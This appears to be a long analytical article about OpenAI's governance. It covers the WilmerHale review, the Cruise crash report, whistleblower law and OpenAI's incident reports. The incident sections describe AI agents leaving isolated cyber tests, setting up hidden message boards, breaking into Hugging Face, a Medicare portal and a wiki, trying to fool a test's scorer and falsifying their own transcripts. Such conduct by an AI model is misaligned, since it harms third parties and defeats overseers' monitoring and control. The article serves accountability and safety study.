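Public sources do not settle whether WilmerHale wrote a report. According to Techzine, no written report came out. PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), relaying a Reuters story, mentions a report that OpenAI has not made public, which implies that one exists. But reporters often use "report" loosely to mean an investigation's findings.

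The court record doesn't settle whether WilmerHale wrote a report either. When Musk asked the judge to exclude the review from the trial, his lawyers attached five exhibits: a set of board resolutions, OpenAI's press release, two emails about media coverage and a social media post by Mira Murati. None of them is a WilmerHale report, but one could exist without having been attached.

OpenAI's wording leaves open whether the special committee read WilmerHale's findings or only heard them from a lawyer. OpenAI wrote that WilmerHale briefed the committee several times on its progress and conclusions, and that the committee made its recommendation "after reviewing the WilmerHale findings".

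It is also unclear what the rest of the board learned. The special committee received the briefings and then made a recommendation to the full board. OpenAI announced the election of three more directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, on the same day as the outcome. Finding out what these directors understood about the firing when they joined would require the board's minutes or their testimony.

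Six people involved in the review said it seemed designed to limit transparency, according to Techzine, which does not name them or specify their roles. Techzine also reports that the review ended without clear findings on the allegations about Altman's integrity. *An OA update*, a forum post from around the end of the review, provides weaker evidence. It relays secondhand claims, without naming a source, that the investigators were not offering confidentiality and were looking only at the firing.

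OpenAI says the special committee gave WilmerHale the resources and authority it needed for a comprehensive review. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because lawyers can thoroughly investigate why a board fired someone without deciding whether each of the board's complaints was true.

### The ruling in *Musk v. Altman*

In February 2026, Musk's lawyers asked the court to keep the review from the jury. They argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary of the conclusions while limiting their ability to examine the review's scope and independence. They also feared that jurors would defer to a prominent law firm instead of weighing the facts themselves, PYMNTS reported.

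Part of the objection concerned selective disclosure. A company that controls the privilege over an investigation can announce the findings it likes and withhold the interviews and documents behind them, so its opponent has to argue against a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it. Courts therefore often refuse to let a party rely on part of a privileged communication while concealing the rest.

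Gonzalez Rogers, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, mostly sided with Musk in her order of March 25. She allowed witnesses to mention that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, which she considered "neither surprising nor controversial", but not that it had relied on an independent investigation by a prominent firm. She also saw no basis for admitting any of the five exhibits, including the press release with the findings.

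She reasoned that if OpenAI supported its position by describing the investigation's scope or nature, Musk would be entitled to challenge that description, and the court would have to hold a "mini-trial" on the investigation. She didn't find that WilmerHale had been biased or that OpenAI had abused its privilege.

The ruling kept OpenAI from relying on WilmerHale's reputation, but it also denied outsiders a chance to learn how the review was done. A mini-trial might have revealed what the committee asked the firm to do, whom the lawyers interviewed and whether they wrote anything down. With the review out of the case, neither side had much reason to question witnesses about it in open court.

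### The report on Cruise

The review that followed Cruise's crash shows how much a company can release, though the crash had little to do with the kind of AI that OpenAI builds. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's permit for driverless cars, alleging among other things that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging when it briefed the department the day after the crash.

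Cruise retained the law firm Quinn Emanuel on October 25. The firm's clients were Cruise, its holding company and General Motors. They asked the firm to find out what Cruise had told regulators and other officials. The firm left the cars' safety to engineers. According to the report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, the lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They also read an analysis of the crash's technical causes by Exponent, an engineering consultancy.

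With this evidence they could trace what managers knew almost hour by hour:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2, 9:29 p.m. | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| 11:50 p.m. | David Estrada, the head of government affairs, complains to a colleague about the company's fear of releasing an "exonerating video" |
| October 3, 12:53 a.m. | Cruise posts a press release that leaves out the dragging, which its drafters don't yet know about |
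| 1:06 a.m. | Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, sends Estrada and the chief legal officer a four-second clip that shows only the Nissan hitting the pedestrian |
| 3:45 a.m. | A director of systems integrity posts in the company's emergency chat channel that the car moved with the pedestrian underneath |
| 6:28 a.m. | Employees get a link to a 45-second video that shows the dragging |
| Later that day | Cruise briefs the mayor's office, the DMV and federal regulators without pointing out the dragging |

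Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the morning of October 3. More than 100 employees had learned of it before the briefings, including some who gave them. The lawyers found that Cruise had meant to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but that poor internet connections had probably kept officials from seeing it properly in three meetings. They found no evidence that anyone had shown regulators Vogt's four-second clip.

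The lawyers bluntly criticized senior managers, citing poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators and a basic misunderstanding of what Cruise owed the government and the public. Leaders were so intent on correcting news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the first collision that they left out the dragging, and they did not correct the company's public account after seeing the full video. The lawyers wrote that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, which was the most serious charge.

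That wording is as cautious as WilmerHale's "did not mandate removal". But someone who doubts Quinn Emanuel's conclusion can read the executives' messages, follow the timeline and argue for a different conclusion. The programmer Dan Luu used the report to check press coverage. After reading five news stories about it and skimming the report itself, he suspected that four of the stories were written by people who hadn't read it.

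Readers can also see where the report is weak. The lawyers did not interview any of the regulators, so they heard only the company's side of the meetings. A forensic review could not determine which video Cruise had shown the DMV, although that was central to the dispute. The finding that Cruise played or tried to play the full video therefore rests on documents and employees' memories.

A separate article in Fortune (2024) notes that the investigation never established exactly what Cruise's remote assistance team saw that night. A footnote in the report helps explain why. A Cruise employee had interviewed members of the team soon after the crash, and according to the interview notes, one operator had seen the pedestrian land on the hood and heard bumps, while another had seen the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two operators only after Cruise's mass layoffs on December 14.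 One declined to be interviewed and the other didn't reply.

In another footnote, the lawyers wrote that Cruise largely operated independently of General Motors, which owned about 79% of the holding company. That may well be right, but the claim is convenient for General Motors, which was one of the firm's clients, so the review can't be treated as independent just because it was published.

### Why Cruise published

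Cruise said it published the report because understanding where it had fallen short would help the company and its industry learn from the crash. It also had self-interested reasons to publish. On January 12, 2024, Robert Mason, an administrative law judge at the Public Utilities Commission, had ordered Cruise to attach the report to a settlement motion due on January 30. By publishing on January 25, Cruise lost at most a few days of secrecy and could present the release as its own choice.

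Cruise also needed regulators' trust to get back on the road in California. The DMV, the utilities commission, the federal highway safety agency, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations or inquiries. Criticizing the company's leadership was easier by then because many of the leaders had left. Vogt, the chief product officer and the vice president of communications were gone, and nine other people had departed in December, including leaders from the legal and government affairs teams.

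OpenAI was under much less pressure in March 2024. It did not need a permit to offer ChatGPT, and there is no sign that any judge had ordered it to publish WilmerHale's findings. James Park, a law professor at UCLA, had told Bloomberg Law that because regulators were interested in OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, secrecy might hurt the company by making it seem to have something to hide. OpenAI evidently decided that a summary was enough.

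### The case for confidentiality

One argument for keeping reviews confidential is that witnesses speak more freely in private. An engineer may hesitate to criticize a chief executive who could read the transcript. The Cruise report doesn't refute this, because many of the witnesses may have expected their words to stay private. Its pages carry the heading "Privileged and Confidential", and Mason ordered its disclosure more than two months after the review began.

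Confidentiality gives witnesses limited protection because attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, and lawyers normally warn employees before an interview that the company can disclose what they say. If the claim in *An OA update* is right, OpenAI's witnesses were not promised confidentiality at all. Much of the strongest evidence about Cruise came from messages that people had already written, so it did not depend on their candor in interviews.

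Legal exposure is a more serious problem for the company. Plaintiffs and prosecutors can use a published report to work out which documents to request and which witnesses to call. Cruise accepted this risk while the Justice Department was investigating it, but it also had to recover a suspended permit and obey a judge's order. Its example shows that a company will publish when secrecy would do it more harm, but gives little reason to expect an AI developer to publish without similar pressure. If every review were likely to become public, some boards might commission fewer or ask narrower questions.

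Confidentiality can also be fairer to individuals. People criticized in a law firm's report can't cross-examine the witnesses against them, as they could in court. Quinn Emanuel dealt with this partly by naming senior executives while referring to many junior staff only by their roles. Executives who make decisions for a company have a weaker claim to anonymity than a contractor who took photographs at the scene. Cruise also removed confidential business information from Exponent's analysis before publishing it. Still, a company can use a report to blame people who have left, and the published evidence may not include their best defense.

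None of these arguments justifies withholding everything beyond a short summary. A board can publish the firm's instructions, say whether a written report exists and list the kinds of records the lawyers could not get, all without identifying a witness. It can also say which allegations the firm confirmed, rejected or did not examine. That disclosure carries some legal risk, since a confirmed allegation may help a plaintiff. But without it, outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale confirmed Sutskever's allegation that Altman had lied about safety protocols, rejected it or reached no conclusion.

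## What do published incident reports say about management?

Companies commission reviews of their executives' conduct and also publish incident reports, which explain a technical failure and how the company plans to prevent another. Managers appear in these reports only in passing, so an investigator has to gather evidence about them from sentences mainly about software.

The most detailed example so far is the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, which work through a task in many steps without supervision, and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face and broke into its systems between July 11 and 13. Most ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend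 to release.

On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

### Human decisions in OpenAI's report

The table groups the points in OpenAI's report where people made a choice or reacted to something they saw. OpenAI does not identify an executive who approved any of them.

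| When | Decision or response | Who, according to OpenAI | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | Train a research model to be very persistent and to work with other agents | Not stated | Persistence helps with complex tasks |
| Before the incident | Run cyber tests without the safeguards used in products | Not stated | To measure the models' full abilities |
| Before the incident | Let agents use some shared internal services | Not stated | To balance security and usefulness |
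| Before the incident | Let some agents reason for far longer than products allow | Not stated | To measure maximum ability |
| Before the incident | Focus monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding, not research runs | Not stated | None |
| Around May 26 | Observe an agent using a message board and agents using the internet without permission | "An internal team" | No response described |
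| June 27 | Advise that a suspicious evaluation does not need to stop | On-call response staff | None |
| July 5–6 | Take a compromised internal service offline, then rebuild it with fixes | Incident responders, for part of the work | Signs of an administrator-level compromise |
| July 6 | Tell JFrog, which makes the service's software, about a flaw | Not stated | None beyond "responsible" disclosure |
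| July 7 | Resume cyber tests | Not stated | None |
| July 17 | Contact Hugging Face as a customer | Not stated | To check whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | Stop the tests, then block them | Incident responders, for the first steps | An alert and early findings |
| July 20 | Tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably involved | Responders made the first contact | Both companies had found the same stolen credentials |
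| July 21 | Disclose the incident publicly | Not stated | None for the date |
| July 23–25 | Shut down the research model and its relatives | Not stated | None |
| After the discovery | Bring in outside lawyers, security experts, METR and Redwood Research | Not stated | To validate findings and assess the models' behavior |

OpenAI explains most of its choices about how to set up the tests, but not why it let the evaluation continue on June 27 or why it restarted cyber tests on July 7. Managers may have thought the fixes of July 5 and 6 had made a restart safe, but that is a guess.

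When the on-call staff gave their advice in June, responders had already found that agents were using an improvised message board. OpenAI also seems to have been able to stop the evaluation, since on July 19 responders began shutting down the same kind of evaluation less than six hours after an alert. OpenAI does not say who received the June advice or whether anyone considered overruling it.

Only one sentence in the report concerns what leaders knew before the break-in. OpenAI wrote that, as of July 5 and 6, the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But responders had found the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen an agent using it in May. Apparently the information did not reach the people in charge of acting on it, or they did not grasp its importance. The sentence covers only one group of leaders,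 so it leaves open what more senior executives knew and whether anyone told them about the administrator-level compromise that responders found on July 5.

OpenAI plans to "clarify decision rights" over pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving a restart. This suggests that in July it was unclear who could keep the tests paused, although companies also clarify rules that worked.

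The report contains little about the bodies that are supposed to oversee safety. OpenAI wrote that the investigation and remedies had been subject to review through its safety governance processes, and it described the roles of the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It gave no dates and reported no recommendations or objections, so an outsider can't tell whether the committee changed anything.

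The report is more useful on whether earlier choices contributed to the harm. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If that is right, and if the people alerted would have stopped the tests, then the earlier choice to concentrate this monitoring on coding contributed to the break-in. The events of June 27 give reason to doubt that they would have stopped the tests.

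The dates in these reports also need checking. OpenAI's public timeline lists the rebuilding of the compromised service under July 8, a day after testing resumed, but the technical report lists the rebuilt service as online early on July 6. The July 6 date is probably right because it comes with an exact time, but an investigator would want the original log, because resuming testing before the rebuild would look more careless.

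Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* said the report showed that OpenAI had missed, and failed to act on, several warnings. OpenAI put it more mildly, writing that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI is still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing. Most of the evidence about managers would be in that review, but OpenAI does not promise in the report to publish the results. Legal privilege may also cover some of the existing evidence. The security company CrowdStrike was among the experts assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers, and companies often use this arrangement so that they can claim privilege over experts' findings.

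### The terms of the outside investigation

METR and Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, the last on August 15 and 16. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the data.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. The agreement also limited it to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behavior. OpenAI had asked for the last question, which was sensible because many tasks in the test, ExploitGym, are impossible to solve as intended, and agents given impossible tasks tended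 to look for ways to cheat. None of the seven questions covered who at OpenAI had chosen ExploitGym or whether they knew about the impossible tasks.

The agreement excluded all other questions, including:

- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- how the behavior had arisen in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security compromise extended
- how effective OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were

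The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. Almost everything the two reports contain about management therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

The June 27 alert fell within the period that OpenAI had set, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from July 7 or later. The period began on July 7 according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, which has the same title as the full report, and Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Whichever start date is correct, the investigators had no mandate to ask why staff had let the evaluation continue.

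OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. It also commented on drafts, and the authors changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it.

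Wijk and colleagues disclosed another pressure in a footnote. They knew their work might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and wrote that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims. They also praised OpenAI's openness and thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for investigating misbehavior by AI models.

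Some evidence supports this favorable view. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and later had 285. When they found that even this larger set covered only a minority of the relevant activity, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a nearly complete set of about 1,300. They discovered only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

OpenAI wrote that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to find or steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI's account left out the agents' prompt. According to Wijk and colleagues, who described it, the prompt made it clear that agents should use only the intended method. This is evidence that nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to cheat.

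Critics nevertheless objected to the terms. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports three objections:

- Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs.
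- David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access, and called for dozens of properly independent investigators.
- Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope".

Wildeford's comparison is only partly fair. The investigators could not run experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it, but they did get most of the transcripts. He was right about the limited time. The investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, and agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. Krueger's objection is harder to answer because the investigators conceded part of it in a footnote.

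The limited scope is the biggest problem for an investigator interested in management. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release redacted logs of the agents' activity, according to Fortune (2026). The logs would let outsiders check what the agents did but would probably reveal little about their supervisors. Investigators would need to question staff about their own decisions to learn more about management. Wijk and colleagues spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, mainly about the agents and the data. Several researchers told them that the models involved had tended to create unauthorized message boards since at least May. Wijk and colleagues do not say when the researchers learned this or whether they told a manager.

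### When OpenAI told the people affected

When a company discovers that its agents have broken into someone else's system, it has to decide whom to tell, when and how. Executives and lawyers would normally be involved, so the length of a delay in disclosure is evidence about leadership even when no document explains it.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
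|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20, though staff had seen warning signs since May | July 20 | July 21, from OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 19, Australian time | August 12 at the latest | September 10 | September 24, Australian time, from the prime minister |
| German wiki | May to early July | Disputed: possibly June, or some weeks before September 4 | No date reported | September 4, from Reuters |

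OpenAI notified Hugging Face on the same day it found evidence that its agents were involved in the break-in. But OpenAI had little to gain from waiting, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16, was investigating it, and had already found traces that pointed to OpenAI's systems. The quick notice is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders would do if nobody else knew about an incident.

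The Australian case is a better test of that. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government website with statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance program. The government had not noticed the breach. OpenAI found it in a review it started after the Hugging Face incident, as described in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The best evidence on timing comes from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by August 12 and emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, on September 10, about four weeks later. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the break-in to July 18, but this is probably a mistake for June 18,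 the date in US time. The July date would make the overall delay a month shorter.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the four-week delay to "validating and investigating the facts". That may be true, since the email described the agent's actions in fair detail. However, OpenAI had told JFrog about a software flaw only a day after responders found its own service compromised. An investigator would need the internal messages from August 12 to September 10 to see how much of the delay was technical work and how much was waiting for approval.

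OpenAI sent the email to a mailbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. It is hard to tell from the choice of address whether leaders were involved. A security team might well use such a mailbox to report an ordinary flaw without asking anyone. But OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own agent, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the way it did so was unacceptable.

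The government also had failures. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that word of the breach took nine days to reach Albanese's office after the email, and that an official inquiry is examining why government systems had not detected the agent.

In the German case, agents used a little-visited wiki for programmers as a message board and made more than 15,000 edits. Outside researchers discovered them in late August. Citing two people familiar with the matter, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters on September 4 that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*).

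Some people at OpenAI may have known much sooner. Willison, a software developer who summarized the researchers' timeline, notes that the activity dropped to zero on June 22, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down. The researchers also traced visits to the wiki back to OpenAI. This evidence is circumstantial, since the agents could have stopped because their tasks ended, and another burst of edits followed on July 1 and 2. Both accounts could be right if staff stopped the agents in June and senior officials heard about it only in August.

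OpenAI acknowledged on September 5 that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan points out that the company did not say what it had known or when. OpenAI argued that the AI industry had no standard for disclosing such behavior and promised to publish a framework. This defense has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code OpenAI had signed set deadlines for two categories of incident, and that this one did not fit neatly into either. But without a rule, the decision was up to OpenAI's leaders, who could have disclosed the incident voluntarily.

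The European Commission has confirmed that OpenAI sent it a report about the wiki, but it has not confirmed when. The date would at least show by when someone at OpenAI knew enough to report it.

There are conflicting accounts of what happened inside the company. Four people told Reuters that others at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the investigation of the agents. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident, but its denial did not cover other executives. Nolan writes that, according to Reuters, executives had pressured employees to keep quiet about the wiki. The September 4 Reuters story includes the claim of resistance but not the claim of pressure, so the claim of pressure warrants more caution.

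By the time of OpenAI's August 26 report, its security team had documented the Medicare breach, and officials also knew about the wiki, if Reuters' sources are right. The report mentions neither. A spokesperson said the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in that report. That is a reasonable explanation for leaving it out of the report, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI published nothing separate about the wiki until after Reuters had reported on it.

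### What an investigator can take from the reports

Incident reports are good evidence of when staff noticed a problem and which technical steps they took. They can also show that leaders had an alternative, such as stopping the evaluation in June. The August reports do not cover what the responsible managers stood to gain from continuing, for example whether a model's release depended on finishing the tests. They also do not show whether anyone objected to the July 7 restart.

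The reports do, however, show which records to ask for. There should be an alert from June 27 and a record of the on-call staff's advice, such as a ticket, chat message or call log. OpenAI wrote that responders opened a security incident on July 5, which should have its own file. Someone must also have given the instruction to resume testing two days later. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI when the report came out, and other states had asked the company to preserve its internal documents, according to Axios.

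## What can employees disclose, and what protects them?

OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in does not show whether anyone inside the company had objected to how it ran its tests. Employees provided some of this information a month later. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), reports that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident because they were worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

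The reporters saw the messages, which suggest that some executives were warned. The replies also include the reason the executives gave at the time, which OpenAI's own report left out when it described where the company had concentrated its monitoring. But the story does not name the executives or date the emails. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. That doesn't establish that either Brockman or Stuckey received the emails.

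A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger. The law protects only certain reports made to certain recipients. It may have protected the two employees when they emailed their executives, but probably not when they showed the emails to a newspaper.

### Five ways to disclose

| Route | What it can prove | Protection for an employee in California |
|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint | That the recipient had a warning, and when | Strong if it concerns a breach of the law or, for some safety staff, a catastrophic risk |
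| Report to an authority | Little in public at first, but it can start an inquiry that obtains documents | Strong, on the same subjects |
| Sworn testimony | What the witness saw and heard, with a penalty for lying | Strong when a court or authority requires it |
| Open letter | That certain people held a view on a certain date | Weak |
| Leak to the press or an outside group | Whatever the leaked records prove, if they are genuine and complete | Almost none |

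An internal complaint is often the best evidence of what leaders knew, because it has a date and a recipient. But the company holds it, so outsiders usually see it only after a leak or a court order.

Reports to authorities can stay secret for years. One became public in July 2024, when the Washington Post obtained a letter in which whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's employment agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The letter is evidence of what the whistleblowers alleged, but it was up to the SEC to determine whether the agreements broke the law.

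A witness under subpoena normally has to answer even after signing a confidentiality agreement, which is why former OpenAI staff could describe private conversations in the Musk trial.

Open letters reveal more about opinion inside a company than about any one decision. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for slower AI development. That number is hard for the company to dismiss, but it doesn't show what any executive did in response. California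 law restricts employers from controlling their employees' political activities, and although it wasn't written for warnings about AI, it might help someone who signs a petition to the government.

### SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the first whistleblower rules written for AI developers. They prohibit a developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or from using a contract to prevent those disclosures. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from stolen model weights and injuries caused by loss of control over a model.

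The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* contains the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

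- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

According to the law's text on FindLaw, the employee may tell California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and private safety groups are not on the list. Members of Congress may not count as a "federal authority" either, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI.

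The case of the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring shows how hard these definitions can be to apply. An autonomous cyberattack is on the list, but to rely on the catastrophic risk rule, the employees would have needed reasonable cause to believe that poor monitoring could foreseeably lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. There is no sign that the Hugging Face break-in did damage on that scale, although the test concerns the risk beforehand, not the outcome.

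They might have been safer reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An older section of California's Labor Code protects any employee, not just a covered one, who reports a suspected violation of these duties to the government or to someone inside the company with authority to correct it, with no minimum amount of damage required. LawAI notes that employees now have legal protection for the first time when they report a company's misleading safety claims.

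SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it doesn't have to share a report with anyone accused in it. This may be the most useful part of the law for someone reconstructing a decision, because there should be a record of when a warning sent through this channel reached the directors.

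An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that protected activity contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can also order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case is pending, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when deciding whether to do so.

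The law has large gaps. It does not cover contractors, who do much of the model testing. A company is free to try to identify an anonymous reporter, and it may well succeed because few people are entitled to use the channel. Someone who uses the channel in good faith but lacks "reasonable cause" for the concern has no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and fires them. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking other parts of SB 53 but no more than $10,000 for retaliating, so a lawsuit is the more serious threat.

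### The European rules and the bill in Congress

Article 87 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the EU's general whistleblower directive from 2019 to people who report violations of the Act. The article took effect on August 2, 2026. The directive covers contractors, shareholders, managers, trainees and former staff as well as employees. It also protects a whistleblower's relatives and colleagues who could suffer retaliation, for example because they work for the same company.

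The person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of the Act. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has run an online reporting tool since November 2025.

Unlike SB 53, the directive can protect someone who goes public. The protection applies if an authority has received a report and taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. It also applies if the person reasonably believes that the public is in imminent or obvious danger, that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to one would lead to retaliation. Passing documents privately to a safety group doesn't obviously qualify, because the directive defines public disclosure as putting information in the public domain.

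The directive works through each member state's employment law, so an OpenAI employee in Dublin can rely on it more easily than one in San Francisco, even if both know about the same breach.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with three Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors, and the Senate referred it to a committee. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

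The bill, S. 1792, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report security weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists Congress, the Justice Department and the employee's boss among the permitted recipients. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay.

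The bill would not protect employees who go to the press. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has proposed adding protection for public disclosure when reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Contracts can silence employees even when no one threatens to fire them. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

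Altman replied on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, that the provision should never have been in the documents, and that he hadn't known about it but should have. He added that a team had been correcting the exit paperwork for about a month.

A few days later Vox published some of the documents. Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated April 10, 2023, for the company that held employees' equity. The papers gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or keep them from selling it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed an exit letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed one of the agreements not to criticize OpenAI.

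The documents weaken Altman's denial but do not disprove it. His signature proves that he approved the papers and had the chance to learn about the power to cancel equity, but he may not have read the clause, since chief executives sign many long legal documents prepared by their lawyers. He could also have known about the power without knowing that staff were using it to pressure people who were leaving.

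The evidence about Kwon is stronger because his letter stated the demand in plain language. Kwon said his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he took responsibility for not noticing it sooner. His statement and Altman's reply together mean that some people at OpenAI knew about the problem by roughly April 2024, before the press reported it. An investigator would still want to know who first raised it and whether they told Altman.

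OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where those obligations were mutual. SB 53 has since barred frontier developers from using contracts to prevent disclosures that the law protects, but it does not ban all non-disparagement clauses.

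### The dismissals of autumn 2026

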